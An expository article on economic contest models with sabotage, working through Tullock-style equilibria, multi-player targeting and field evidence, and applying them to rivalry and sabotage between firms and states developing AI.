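# Contest models with sabotage and their application to rivalry between AI projects

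## Setting up the model: players, prize, effort and sabotage

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and cannot recover those resources, win or lose. Elections, lawsuits, patent races, lobbying campaigns, promotions inside a firm and wars are all examples. Contest theorists, who work in a branch of game theory, study how much the rivals will spend, who is likely to win, and how much of the prize's value the competition uses up. In the early models, rivals could only spend on improving their own chances through greater effort. Models with sabotage also let them spend on making a rival do worse.

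Economists developed contest models with sabotage to study office politics and lobbying. The models also apply in an obvious way to artificial intelligence, where a small number of firms and states compete for a prize that some of them think is enormous, and where a competitor that cannot catch the leader may still be able to slow it down. How well the models fit depends on who the players are, what they would win, how much damage sabotage does and what the saboteur gives up to carry it out. A large part of the value of modelling comes from having to specify these things.

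### A contest without sabotage

Corchón's *The theory of contests* defines a contest by five elements: a set of players, the actions open to them, a prize, a function that gives the cost of each action, and a function that turns everyone's actions into chances of winning, which economists call the contest success function. The players' spending is a sunk cost, meaning they can't recover it whatever the result. For example, a firm that lobbies unsuccessfully has still paid its lobbyists, whereas a losing bidder in an ordinary auction keeps his money.

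The standard example comes from Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on rent-seeking, the pursuit of favours such as a monopoly licence. Two players compete for a prize, V, worth 100 to each. Player 1 spends e₁ on productive effort (spending that raises its own output) and player 2 spends e₂. Player 1's chance of winning is its share of the total, e₁/(e₁ + e₂), or one half if nobody spends anything. Its expected payoff is therefore

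100 × e₁/(e₁ + e₂) − e₁

To predict what the players do, theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Player 1 raises its effort until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when 100 × e₂/(e₁ + e₂)² = 1. Because the players are identical, both choose the same effort e. The condition becomes 100/(4e) = 1, so e = 25. Each player wins half the time, so its expected winnings are 50 and its expected gain after subtracting effort is 25.

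When both players spend 25, each has a payoff of 25, and neither can do better by changing its spending alone. If player 1 cuts its spending to 20 while player 2 stays at 25, player 1's chance of winning drops to 44.4% and its payoff to 24.4. If player 1 spends 30 instead, its chance rises to 54.5%, but its payoff falls to 24.5. Both players would do better if they agreed to spend 5 each, which would give each a payoff of 45. But a player who expects the other to spend 5 does best by spending about 17.4, which gives it a 78% chance of winning and a payoff of about 60, so the agreement needs an enforcer. The model does not yet include sabotage.

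Player 1's best reply to any e₂ is √(100 × e₂) − e₂, so it spends less when the race is lopsided. It spends 25 against a rival spending 25, but only 16 against a rival spending 4 or 64, and nothing against a rival spending 100 or more. Players also spend less when effort has less influence on who wins. If each effort enters the contest success function raised to a power a, with a no greater than 1, Corchón's formula gives spending of 25 × a for each player. At a = 0.5, each spends 12.5 and has an expected payoff of 37.5.

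Tullock's function, one of several options, compares efforts as a ratio, so efforts of 20 against 10 give the player making more effort a 67% chance of winning, while 120 against 110 gives it only 52%. A difference form depends only on the gap, which is 10 in both cases, so it gives the same chance in each. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a two-player model of AI competition, uses a difference form, the logistic curve. When neither side races, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is the mathematical constant, Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the level of technological uncertainty. A lead equal to σ gives a 73% chance, and a lead of twice σ gives 88%. Corchón objects to difference forms in general because the answer can change with the units of measurement, such as dollars or cents. The ratio form also has an odd implication, since a player that makes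 no effort is certain to lose to a rival that makes even a tiny effort.

### Adding sabotage

Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, name Dye (1984) and Lazear (1989) as the first economists to account for destructive behaviour in contests. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear argued that some narrowing of pay differences is efficient in firms where employees' rewards depend on how they compare with colleagues. In 2000 Kai Konrad modelled sabotage in rent-seeking contests, where an interest group can promote its own project or damage a competitor's.

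Sabotage can affect society differently in workplace and lobbying models. In Lazear's workplace model, employees produce something valuable, so sabotage destroys value. Lobbying effort may itself be wasteful, and Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that sabotage can leave society better off by discouraging such effort. Anyone modelling rivalry between AI projects has to decide which case is closer, because whether slower AI development counts as a loss or a benefit to society depends on that choice.

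With sabotage allowed, player i chooses both productive effort eᵢ and sabotage sᵢ, and its payoff becomes

πᵢ = V × pᵢ(e, s) − Cᵢ(eᵢ, sᵢ)

Here pᵢ is player i's chance of winning, which now depends on everyone's effort (e) and sabotage (s), and Cᵢ is player i's total cost. The chance rises or stays the same as player i's own effort and sabotage increase, and falls or stays the same as its rivals' effort and their sabotage of it increase. With more than two players, sᵢ is a list with one entry for each rival, because player i must choose whom to sabotage. V is how much more winning is worth than losing. Chowdhury and Gürtler write the loser's prize as a separate term, but a player receives at least that much whether it wins or loses, so only the difference between the prizes affects its choices.

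The cost of sabotage may include the effort of carrying it out, the cost of hiding it, and the punishment if someone detects it. A player adds sabotage until the last unit's contribution to its chance of winning, multiplied by V, equals that unit's cost. Suppose V is 100, both players exert 25 units of effort, and player 1 can destroy 5 units of its rival's output. Player 1's chance of winning rises from 50% to 55.6%, a gain worth 5.6, so the sabotage is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Five more units of its own effort would cost 5 and gain it only 4.5.

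*Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) distinguishes models in which sabotage cuts the rival's output, models in which it cuts the value the rival places on the prize, and models in which it raises the rival's unit cost of effort. The last two are closely related. A rival with unit cost k has the payoff V × p − k × e. Dividing by k gives (V/k) × p − e, so doubling the rival's unit cost has the same effect on its behaviour as halving the value it places on the prize.

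The exponent a measures how strongly output responds to a player's own effort, and b measures how strongly it responds to rivals' sabotage. Sabotage has unit cost c and effectiveness θ.

### What sabotage is not

In Chowdhury and Gürtler's account, a saboteur damages a rival for material benefit, in this case a better chance at the prize. This motive distinguishes sabotage from punishment, which is typically a response to a broken norm or unfairness and is often carried out with no expectation of material return. It also distinguishes sabotage from what they call nastiness, the pleasure some people take in destroying what others have. Sabotage overlaps with cheating. An athlete who takes banned drugs cheats by improving his own performance, which is not sabotage. A boxer who puts an irritant on his gloves to blind his opponent, as Sonny Liston allegedly did against Muhammad Ali in the 1960s,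 commits both. Sabotage can also be legal, and Amegashie gives negative election advertising as an example.

These distinctions are clear in theory but much less clear in practice. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit several Russian data centres, including sites of Yandex and Sberbank, the country's leading AI developers. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, said the strikes appeared to target Moscow's AI plans, and also reported Ukraine's explanation that it was responding to Russian attacks on its own data sites. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, calls the strikes retaliation and expects them to have minimal effect on the global AI race, in which Russia is far from the front.

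These strikes make more sense as moves in the war, which is also a contest but for a different prize, and it would be a mistake to model them as moves in a contest for AI leadership. Retaliation makes the distinction even less clear, since a state that hits back to prevent the next attack does expect to gain from it.

Motive is no easier to determine in small cases. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern in 2024 for allegedly tampering with an internal model-training project. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company attributed the tampering to dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources. The allegation describes sabotage in the economists' sense if he hoped to gain a larger share of those resources. If he was only angry, it describes punishment or spite, which a model built on V does little to explain.

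### Reading AI rivalry as a contest

The players may be firms or states. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that must decide whether to hold back their pace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a deterrence regime between states, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. The type of player determines what sabotage is available and who can restrain it. Courts, for example, can punish a firm. A workplace tournament also has an organiser who can alter the prizes or discipline saboteurs, whereas Chowdhury and Gürtler note that a war may have no organiser. Remedies from workplace tournaments therefore carry over to war only if someone can apply them.

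Output is harder to define. It could mean the capability of a developer's best model, the computing power it has for training, or the revenue from what it sells. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* separates internal from public capabilities and assumes that internal ones become observable, and start to generate profit and risk, only after a deployment lag. A rival that watches released products therefore sees old output, and a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds. Estimates of a gap can also differ widely. KSL reports that Sberbank has put Russian developers' lag behind the global leaders at up to nine months, while Martin cites a Kremlin-aligned university that put Russia's lag at as much as three to five years. A model in which the laggard's decision to attack depends on the size of the gap would produce very different results for those two figures.

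Writers on AI rivalry differ most in how they model the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to artificial general intelligence as close to winner-takes-all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* values a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 1 − W, so the prize spread is W, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) measures the prize relative to cooperation, so a value of 2 for winning means that a state values technological dominance twice as highly as keeping to an agreement that preserves the current balance of power.

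That figure is easy to misuse because V also depends on what losing is worth. For example, if a state values winning at 2 and losing at 0, its V is 2. If it thinks it could live quite well as the loser and values losing at 0.8, its V is 1.2, and it has much less reason to put effort into its own project or sabotage its rival's.

Sabotage between AI projects ranges from legal and commercial obstruction to the use of explosives. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit in which Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Such a suit is sabotage if the company files it to tie up a rival's engineers and money, but not if the company is trying to recover what it believes the rival stole, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. Governments can also withhold inputs, which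 raises the rival's cost of effort in the payoff formula. Sberbank's chief executive has called the difficulty of buying modern chips, which Western sanctions restrict, the biggest reason for Russia's lag in AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the harsher actions against rivals as a series of escalating steps. States begin with espionage, move to covert sabotage by insiders or hackers, may then consider physical attacks on data centres, and in dire circumstances extend hostilities to other targets. Espionage alone doesn't lower a rival's output, so a contest model should count it as part of the cost of preparing the later steps.

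Physical sabotage is no longer hypothetical, though its effects are hard to measure. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report, says most experts expect repairs to the Russian sites to take months, if not years. The quotation in its title is one activist's judgement, and at the time of the Sberbank strike neither Sberbank nor Yandex would say whether its supercomputers were damaged. Iranian drones had already hit three Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March, and in September Amazon said it could not restore access to what two of them had hosted. Most customers, however, were running again elsewhere from backups or copies. Much of the output survived even though the buildings were badly damaged, which is a reason to estimate θ from lost output rather than physical damage. By contrast, Martin notes that Yandex's supercomputers run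 on American-designed chips that sanctions make difficult to replace, so this earlier, non-violent obstruction makes each later strike more effective.

### The choices that remain

The payoff formula still leaves most of the model open. A modeller has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. How well sabotage works compared with effort, and at what cost, since this decides how a player splits its spending.
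2. How many rivals there are and whom each one attacks. Weakening the leader helps every other competitor, which tempts each of them to free-ride, leaving the costly act to others while sharing the benefit.
3. How large the gap is between winning and losing.
4. Whether to count non-violent measures that raise a rival's costs, such as export controls.
5. What a player can spend on hardening, which makes its own project more difficult to disrupt.
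6. Whether the victim can detect an attack and trace it, or cannot tell it from an accident.
7. Whether the contest happens once or runs over time, with milestones, leads and a chance to catch up.
8. When a threat of sabotage is enough to stop a rival, and whether the United States and China could make such threats believable to each other.
9. What the prospect of sabotage does to spending on safety.
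10. What happens to all of these answers if nobody knows the size of the prize, or if the winner's mistake would ruin the losers as well.

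## Choosing between building and breaking: when sabotage exceeds effort

A player with more money to spend can build up its own project or damage its rival's. How it divides the money depends on how strongly output responds to each kind of spending, what sabotage costs and how large the prize is. For two equal players, a few lines of algebra give the division.

### Deriving the split

Let each player's output be

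yᵢ = eᵢ^a / (1 + θsⱼ)^b

where sⱼ is the rival's sabotage. If b and θ are both 1, one unit of sabotage halves the rival's output and three units cut it to a quarter, but no amount reduces it to zero. Economists call this multiplicative sabotage, because it removes a proportion of output rather than a fixed quantity. A player's chance of winning is its share of total output. Each unit of effort costs 1 and each unit of sabotage costs c, so player 1's payoff is

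π₁ = V × y₁/(y₁ + y₂) − e₁ − c × s₁

Only the ratio of the two outputs affects who wins:

y₁/y₂ = (e₁/e₂)^a × [(1 + θs₁)/(1 + θs₂)]^b

When the chances are even, raising this ratio by 1% raises player 1's chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth V/400. An extra unit of effort raises the ratio by a proportion of about a/e, and an extra unit of sabotage raises it by about bθ/(1 + θs). Each player keeps spending until the gain from another unit equals its cost:

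- Effort: (V/4) × a/e = 1, so e = aV/4.
- Sabotage: (V/4) × bθ/(1 + θs) = c, so spending on sabotage is c × s = bV/4 − c/θ.

When b = 1, c/θ is the cost of halving the output of a rival that the player has not yet damaged. The sabotage formula gives a negative number when the prize V is below 4c/(bθ), so players sabotage only when V exceeds that threshold. They spend more on sabotage than on effort once (b − a)V/4 is greater than c/θ. However large the prize, this can happen only if b is larger than a, meaning that output responds more strongly to sabotage than to effort.

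In the table's example, a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = θ = 1. Sabotage starts at a prize of 4 and overtakes effort at a prize of 8.

| Prize | Effort | Sabotage spending | Output of each player | Payoff | Payoff without sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.32 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 24 | 0.14 | 13.5 | 37.5 |

Both players' effort rises in proportion to the prize, V. But once sabotage has started, output varies with V^(a − b), so a larger prize reduces output whenever b is larger than a.

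Making sabotage cheaper increases the damage much more than it increases spending. At a prize of 100, cutting c/θ from 10 to 1 raises sabotage spending from 15 to 24, and cutting it again to 0.1 raises spending only to 24.9. Sabotage divides each player's output by 2.5 when c/θ is 10, by 25 when it is 1, and by 250 when it is 0.1.

### Why the odds stay even

At a prize of 100, each player spends 24 on sabotage and divides the other's output by 25, so the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Each still wins half the time, and the sabotage gives neither an advantage. Because the players are equal and any change in the ratio moves their chances by the same amount in opposite directions, they face the same incentives and choose the same spending.

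Neither player would benefit from stopping sabotage alone. A player that stopped while its rival continued would see its chance of winning fall from 50% to about 4%. Even if it then cut its effort to the best level, its payoff would be about 0.3 instead of 13.5. An agreement to abstain would also be unstable without enforcement. If neither player is using sabotage, a single unit costs 1 and raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 67%. The best reply to a rival that abstains and spends 12.5 on effort is to spend about 5.4 on effort and 9.8 on sabotage, which gives an 88% chance of winning and a payoff of about 72.

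If the players differ, sabotage can widen the gap between their chances of winning. Suppose one values the prize at 120 and the other at 100. The first player wins 52.3% of the time without sabotage and 56.8% with it, because that player puts more into both effort and sabotage.

Being willing to sabotage is not always an advantage in larger contests. Klunover (2020), in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, models a four-player elimination tournament in which only some players are willing to sabotage. Under certain conditions, the unwilling players are more likely to win.

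### When the formulas break down

The formulas describe a pure equilibrium, in which each player chooses a single level of effort and a single level of sabotage. Treating the two activities as one budget helps show when such an equilibrium exists. A player that divides its budget optimally changes the ratio of outputs roughly as if it were exerting one kind of effort with exponent a + b. *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) similarly converts its two-player model into a standard Tullock contest, with a cost function that depends on the players' choices, and proves that it has exactly one pure equilibrium.

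In the model here, each player's payoff is

(2 − a − b) × V/4 + c/θ

If a + b is at most 2, the payoff is positive however large the prize. If a + b is greater than 2, the payoff turns negative once the prize is large enough, and a player would do better to spend nothing. With a = 1, b = 1.5 and the other numbers as before, each player would spend 25 on effort and 36.5 on sabotage for an even chance of winning 100, an expected loss of 11.5. Both players spending nothing is not an equilibrium, because a tiny effort by one would then win the whole prize. The players therefore have to randomise, in what is called a mixed equilibrium.

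A pure equilibrium can still exist with a sum slightly above 2 if the prize is small, because the c/θ term keeps the payoff positive. The limit of 2 guarantees a pure equilibrium for a prize of any size.

### How the published models differ

Liu and colleagues find that sabotage can be greater when the players are close in productivity, and that the more productive player doesn't necessarily suffer more attacks. Both results also hold in the model above. If player 1 gets twice as much output as player 2 from the same effort, it wins two thirds of the time, and each player cuts sabotage from 24 to 21.2.

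That result depends on effort and sabotage having separate costs. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a two-player model by Deutscher and colleagues in which the two activities are substitutes. The weaker player gets less from productive effort, so it puts in less effort and sabotages more than the stronger player does. Data from German professional football fit this prediction.

In *Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012), players choose sabotage first and productive effort afterwards. Sabotage raises the rival's unit cost of effort. As the prize grows, productive effort rises to a threshold, after which any further increase in the prize raises only sabotage.

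Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the multiplicative model, where effort always grows with the prize, comes from different definitions of effort. Suppose that s units of sabotage raise the rival's unit cost from 1 to 1 + s. At a prize of 100, each player chooses 24 units of sabotage, which raises the other's unit cost to 25. Each then makes 1 unit of effort, at a cost of 25. The multiplicative model with a = b = 1 gives the same figures under other names, with 25 spent on effort, 24 on sabotage and an output of 1. Whether effort by rival AI projects appears to rise with the prize would therefore depend on whether it is measured by their budgets, which grow, or by the work they complete, which does not.

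Sabotage can also subtract a fixed quantity from output. In the mathematical appendix to Amegashie's 2013 overview, a player's output is its effort minus its rival's sabotage, plus luck, and its total cost depends on the sum of its effort and sabotage. A unit of effort therefore has the same cost as a unit of sabotage and the same effect on the gap between the players' outputs. The model determines the total of the two but not how it is divided, so each unit of sabotage replaces one unit of effort.

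*Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* studies groups in which some members would dislike winning and may sabotage their own side. Baik and Lee (2025) find that any pure equilibrium includes sabotage when its effectiveness is above one threshold, and that none does when its effectiveness is below another. In Chung's *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage*, sabotage disappears when players first choose the prize they will compete for and a more ambitious target makes productive effort more costly.

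The rule that turns outputs into chances of winning matters as much as the way sabotage works. The multiplicative model with a = 0.5 shows this when the ratio rule is replaced with the logistic difference rule, which depends on the gap between outputs. If uncertainty σ is 3.54, players without sabotage still spend 12.5 on effort. When sabotage is possible, they cut effort to 1.5, spend only 1.9 on sabotage and end up better off. Sabotage shrinks both outputs so much that neither player can open a large gap, so luck mostly decides the winner and further spending of either kind is hardly worthwhile.

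The table compares the four cases at a prize of 100. The numbers are illustrations.

| How sabotage works | Effort without sabotage | Effort with sabotage | Units of sabotage | Payoff without sabotage | Payoff with sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides output, ratio rule | 12.5 | 12.5 | 24 | 37.5 | 13.5 |
| Divides output, difference rule | 12.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| Raises the rival's unit cost, ratio rule | 25 | 1 | 24 | 25 | 1 |
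| Subtracts from output, shared cost | 25 | 25 minus sabotage | Not determined | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The subtractive row assumes a cost of (e + s)²/50 and enough luck that one extra unit of output raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%.

The odds stay even in all four cases because the players are equal. Almost everything else depends on functional form, including whether sabotage reduces effort, whether it leaves the players worse off, and how spending responds to the prize. In a 2003 model by Chen, a larger prize raises effort and leaves sabotage unchanged, the reverse of Amegashie's result above the threshold. According to Amegashie's overview, Chen's finding comes from an assumption of linearity.

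Even without sabotage, the ratio rule contains a strong assumption. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) show that in any Tullock contest, extra effort by the player who is exerting more effort makes the other's effort less effective, which they call suppression. Their own contest success function also allows empowerment, in which the leader's effort makes the trailing player's effort more effective.

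Research races are one of their examples. Strong patents produce suppression, but if discoveries spread through imitation, reverse engineering or staff who change jobs, the leader's work helps the follower. Their model is static and doesn't include sabotage, so it can't show how sabotage would change. But it gives anyone modelling AI rivalry good reason to ask how quickly a leader's discoveries leak before choosing the ratio rule.

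### The discouragement effect

Chowdhury and Gürtler use the term "discouragement effect" for the fall in productive effort that occurs when players expect sabotage. This effect is separate from the direct damage. A saboteur may destroy half of a rival's output, and the rival may also produce less because it expects that loss.

The effect doesn't appear in every model. With multiplicative sabotage and the ratio rule, a player that expects to lose 96% of its output still gains the same proportional advantage from working 1% harder, so its effort stays at 12.5. Under the difference rule, the same player gains much less from extra work and cuts its effort sharply. *Rent-seeking contest with two forms of sabotaging efforts* (Minchuk, 2020) finds that, in a symmetric two-player contest, sabotage affects productive effort when it raises a rival's marginal cost but not when it lowers the rival's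 chance of winning. In that model, making a rival AI project's computing power more expensive would affect productive effort, but spoiling its finished work would not.

Laboratory experiments suggest that the possibility of sabotage discourages effort, at least among individuals. Charness and colleagues paid participants a fixed wage for a task and told some of them how they ranked, which improved their performance. When participants could also pay to impair one another's results, they put in significantly less effort than with feedback alone, even though their wage did not depend on rank. In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, participants assessed their competitors' work and under-reported it, which weakened the incentive to work.

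Neither experiment shows how large the effect would be for a firm or a state competing for a prize worth billions. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) found almost no field studies outside sport, because people rarely record sabotage.

Sabotage may also affect teams differently from individual players. When sabotage is impossible, the model in *Sabotage in team contests* has an equilibrium in which some team members leave the work to others. Allowing sabotage removes this free-riding, and some players are no longer discouraged. An AI project is a team, so a model that treats it as a single player may overstate discouragement.

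Economists also use "discouragement effect" for the idea that unequal ability reduces effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, find no robust theoretical foundation for that idea in static contests. Their criticism doesn't apply to discouragement caused by sabotage.

### When sabotage can raise welfare

Sabotage can benefit society when it discourages effort that is wasteful, as lobbying may be. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of an employee who repeatedly lobbies a superior for promotion. If colleagues sabotage this employee, the lobbying may stop, which benefits the firm. They also count exposing a politician's lies as useful sabotage, since it informs voters and makes lying less attractive.

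Sabotage is good for society when effort is wasteful only under some functional forms. Because sabotage also costs money, it saves resources only if it reduces wasteful effort by more than the players spend on it. In the multiplicative model with the ratio rule, effort doesn't fall at all, and the two players' combined spending rises from 25 to 73 for a prize of 100. Under the difference rule, combined spending falls from 25 to about 7. It stays at 25 in the subtractive example and rises from 50 to 98 in the cost-raising example. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) also finds that the possibility of sabotage may increase lobbying effort and the share of the prize's value that contestants use up.

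AI projects also produce useful or harmful output, so the calculation has to include the output lost to sabotage. In the multiplicative example with a prize of 100, sabotage reduces combined output from 7.07 to 0.28 and adds 48 to combined spending. Sabotage therefore leaves society better off only if each unit of lost output would have caused net harm of more than about 7. Someone who expects AI to be beneficial on balance would count the lost output as a further harm.

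### Recognising the wrong functional form

If a player expects a negative payoff and could get zero by dropping out, the solution isn't an equilibrium, even if it satisfies the conditions for effort and sabotage. The cause may be that a + b is too high for the size of the prize.

Solving the model numerically can reveal other faults. If the split between effort and sabotage changes with the program's starting guess, the two activities are probably perfect substitutes, as in the subtractive model with a shared cost. If a tiny change in θ moves players from all effort to all sabotage, the model probably lacks diminishing returns.

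If a model uses s^b in place of (1 + θs)^b, with b below 1, players sabotage each other over even the smallest prize, because the first bit of sabotage has an enormous effect relative to the resources it uses. Such a form can't describe rivals that normally leave each other alone.

The form with the 1 in it allows for no sabotage, but only if sabotage is costly enough, and the modeller should check whether the required cost is realistic. If b = 1 and the prize is 100, two equal rivals refrain from sabotage only if c/θ is at least 25, meaning that halving a rival's output must cost at least a quarter of the prize. If the attacks in question seem to cost far less than that, the model has left out part of the cost, such as penalties or retaliation.

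For AI rivalry, the most important assumption to check may be how much damage sabotage can do. Dividing a project's output by 25 means destroying 96% of it, which is hard to believe if the project keeps copies of its work in several places. Suppose instead that sabotage can destroy at most half of a rival's output, leaving a fraction 0.5 + 0.5/(1 + θs). With a prize of 100, a = 0.5 and c = θ = 1, effort stays at 12.5 but sabotage drops from 24 to 3.5, and each player's payoff is 34. Making sabotage cheaper doesn't restore the earlier result, because spending on it is at most about 4.3 at any price.

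## Finding who is attacked and who leaves it to others

In a contest between two players, sabotage raises the saboteur's chance of winning by as much as it lowers the victim's. With more players, the saboteur still bears the full burden of an attack but shares the benefit with everyone except the victim. It also has to choose a target.

### How the benefit spreads

Suppose n players compete under the ratio rule, and attacks on the same victim add up, whoever makes them. Player j's output is then

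yⱼ = eⱼ^a / (1 + θSⱼ)^b

where Sⱼ is the total sabotage against player j. Each player's chance of winning, p, is its share of total output. If player j's output falls by 1%, total output falls by pⱼ × 1%, and every other player's share grows in that proportion. Player i's chance therefore rises by about pᵢ × pⱼ percentage points.

If all n players are equal, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Sabotage raises the saboteur's chance by 1/n² of a percentage point and lowers the victim's by (n − 1)/n² of a point, so the saboteur gains only 1/(n − 1) of what the victim loses. The saboteur's share is the whole loss with two players, half with three and a ninth with ten.

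The first unit of sabotage cuts the victim's output by a proportion of about bθ and costs c. Attacking a single rival therefore starts to pay only when

V > n²c/(bθ)

With two players, this is the earlier threshold of 4c/(bθ), but it rises to 9c/(bθ) with three players and 100c/(bθ) with ten. With ten equal players, destroying one rival outright would raise the saboteur's chance of winning only from 10% to 11.1%, a gain worth 1.1 if the prize is 100.

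Konrad identified this problem in lobbying contests and called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. Weakening one rival is a public good among the remaining contestants, who benefit whether or not they took part. Amegashie explains that sabotage disappears in Konrad's model when there are enough contestants. He also points out that adding contestants raises their combined effort in a contest without sabotage, but need not do so when sabotage is possible.

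The table illustrates both results for a prize of 100, with a = b = 0.5, c = 1 and θ = 2, so c/(bθ) = 1.

| Players | Effort by each | Sabotage spending by each | Combined spending | Output remaining after sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 5.1 | 48.5 | 30% |
| 5 | 8 | 1.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0 | 45 | 100% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 0 | 47.5 | 100% |

Combined spending falls until sabotage stops, and the usual effect of extra competition appears only after that. The table splits the sabotage equally, but the model determines how much sabotage each player suffers and not who inflicts it.

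Sabotage can also be worthwhile at prizes below the threshold, because the threshold accounts for only one small attack at a time. The threshold is exact when a + b is no more than 1, as in the table. But with a = 0.5 and b = c = θ = 1, the threshold for ten players is 100, and at a prize of 98 a player can still raise its payoff from 5.4 to 5.6 by more than doubling its effort and attacking all nine rivals at once. Modellers should therefore also test large combined moves.

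### Attacking an input that rivals share

One attack may be able to hit every rival, for example by disrupting a supplier they all use. If the saboteur doesn't need that supplier, it gets everything the others lose, because no unharmed rival shares the benefit. Assuming the attack costs as much as an attack on one project and does the same proportional damage to each rival, the threshold falls to n²c/((n − 1)bθ). With ten players, it falls from 100 to 11.1 times c/(bθ), and with three players, from 9 to 4.5 times.

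A saboteur that depends on the same input also damages itself. If its output falls by half as much as its rivals' output, its gain halves and the threshold doubles. If it depends on the input as much as they do, all outputs fall by the same percentage and, under the ratio rule, no project's chance of winning changes. Under the difference rule, chances do change, because an equal percentage cut narrows the gaps between outputs. A trailing project could then gain from an attack that cuts its own output by the same percentage as the leader's.

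### Why rivals attack the strongest

The formula pᵢ × pⱼ also shows which rival is the best target. Suppose three players have chances of winning of 50%, 30% and 20%. A 1% cut in the leader's output raises the weakest player's chance by 0.10 percentage points, while the same cut in the second player's output raises it by 0.06. If both attacks require the same resources, the weakest player should attack the leader first.

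Martin Shubik described a similar logic in 1954 for a three-person duel. If the shooters hit 90%, 70% and 50% of the time and fire simultaneously, each at the more dangerous of the other two, the best shot survives the first volley only 15% of the time, because both opponents must miss. The second-best survives 10% of the time, and the worst always survives because nobody aims at him.

*Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) found that abler employees are attacked more when colleagues compete for promotion. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) explains why, using a model of three or more contestants in which the highest output wins. Overtaking one rival helps a contestant only if they also beat everyone else. They are more likely to be ahead of the weak rivals already, so destroying a unit of the strongest rival's output is more likely to change who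 wins.

In Münster's model, contestants can move sabotage from one target to another at no extra cost, and each unit destroys the same amount of output. If every contestant attacks every rival, they shift their attacks until all n contestants have the same chance of winning, 1/n, however different their abilities. With two able contestants and one weaker one, this can happen even if the weaker one's costs are 2.5 times as high as the others'. With one able contestant and two weaker ones, it can happen only if the weaker ones' costs are at most 1.6 times as high. Above that limit, the two weaker contestants direct all their sabotage at the able one, who still has the best chance of winning.

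Complete equality depends on the assumption that each unit of sabotage subtracts a fixed amount. In the multiplicative model with b = 0.5, sabotage narrows the stronger rival's lead without removing it. If a saboteur attacks two rivals, one of which would otherwise produce twice as much as the other, the stronger rival is still 1.6 times as likely to win as the weaker one.

Münster shows that contestants who are easier to damage are less likely to win, whatever their productive ability. A poorly protected project in second place could therefore be a better target than a well-protected leader.

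### Why the ablest may stay out

If everyone has the same chance of winning, ability may be worth little to the person who has it. In Münster's example, two able contestants face a weaker one whose costs are twice as high. The weaker contestant exerts half as much effort as each of the others, spends half as much in total and still wins a third of the time. The able contestants work harder for the same odds, so they have more reason to stay out. In some cases only the least able enter, so one of them is certain to win.

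This is adverse selection, in which the rules of a competition drive away the participants it most needs. Münster notes that an employer could keep able workers in the contest by paying everyone a fixed sum to take part, but a race between states has no employer to pay it. Chowdhury and Gürtler consider the loss of able participants especially serious where society depends on their efforts, as in patent races whose discoveries benefit others.

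The result applies better to potential entrants than to a leading AI developer, which has already sunk its investment. A capable firm or government that has yet to start might stay out if it expects, before committing its money, that success would bring too much sabotage. Even in Münster's model, though, greater ability doesn't always reduce a contestant's payoff. If the cost of effort rises steeply enough, able contestants don't work much harder than weak ones and keep more of their advantage.

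### What the field evidence can test

The best field data come from judo. In *Sabotage in tournaments*, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) studied 1,422 fights at the 2007 and 2009 World Championships. They measured sabotage by the penalties referees give for illegitimately hindering an opponent, for example by bending back his fingers or fighting too defensively. In 2007 a first penalty gave the opponent a small score, but after a rule change in 2009 it brought only a warning.

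The average number of penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99, and the share of fighters with at least one rose from 34% to 58%. Penalties had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so the increase did not continue an earlier trend. Fighters were also penalized more against highly ranked opponents and less when they were highly ranked themselves. Both correlations were weak (0.15 and −0.04), but the opponent's rank also had the larger effect in the regressions.

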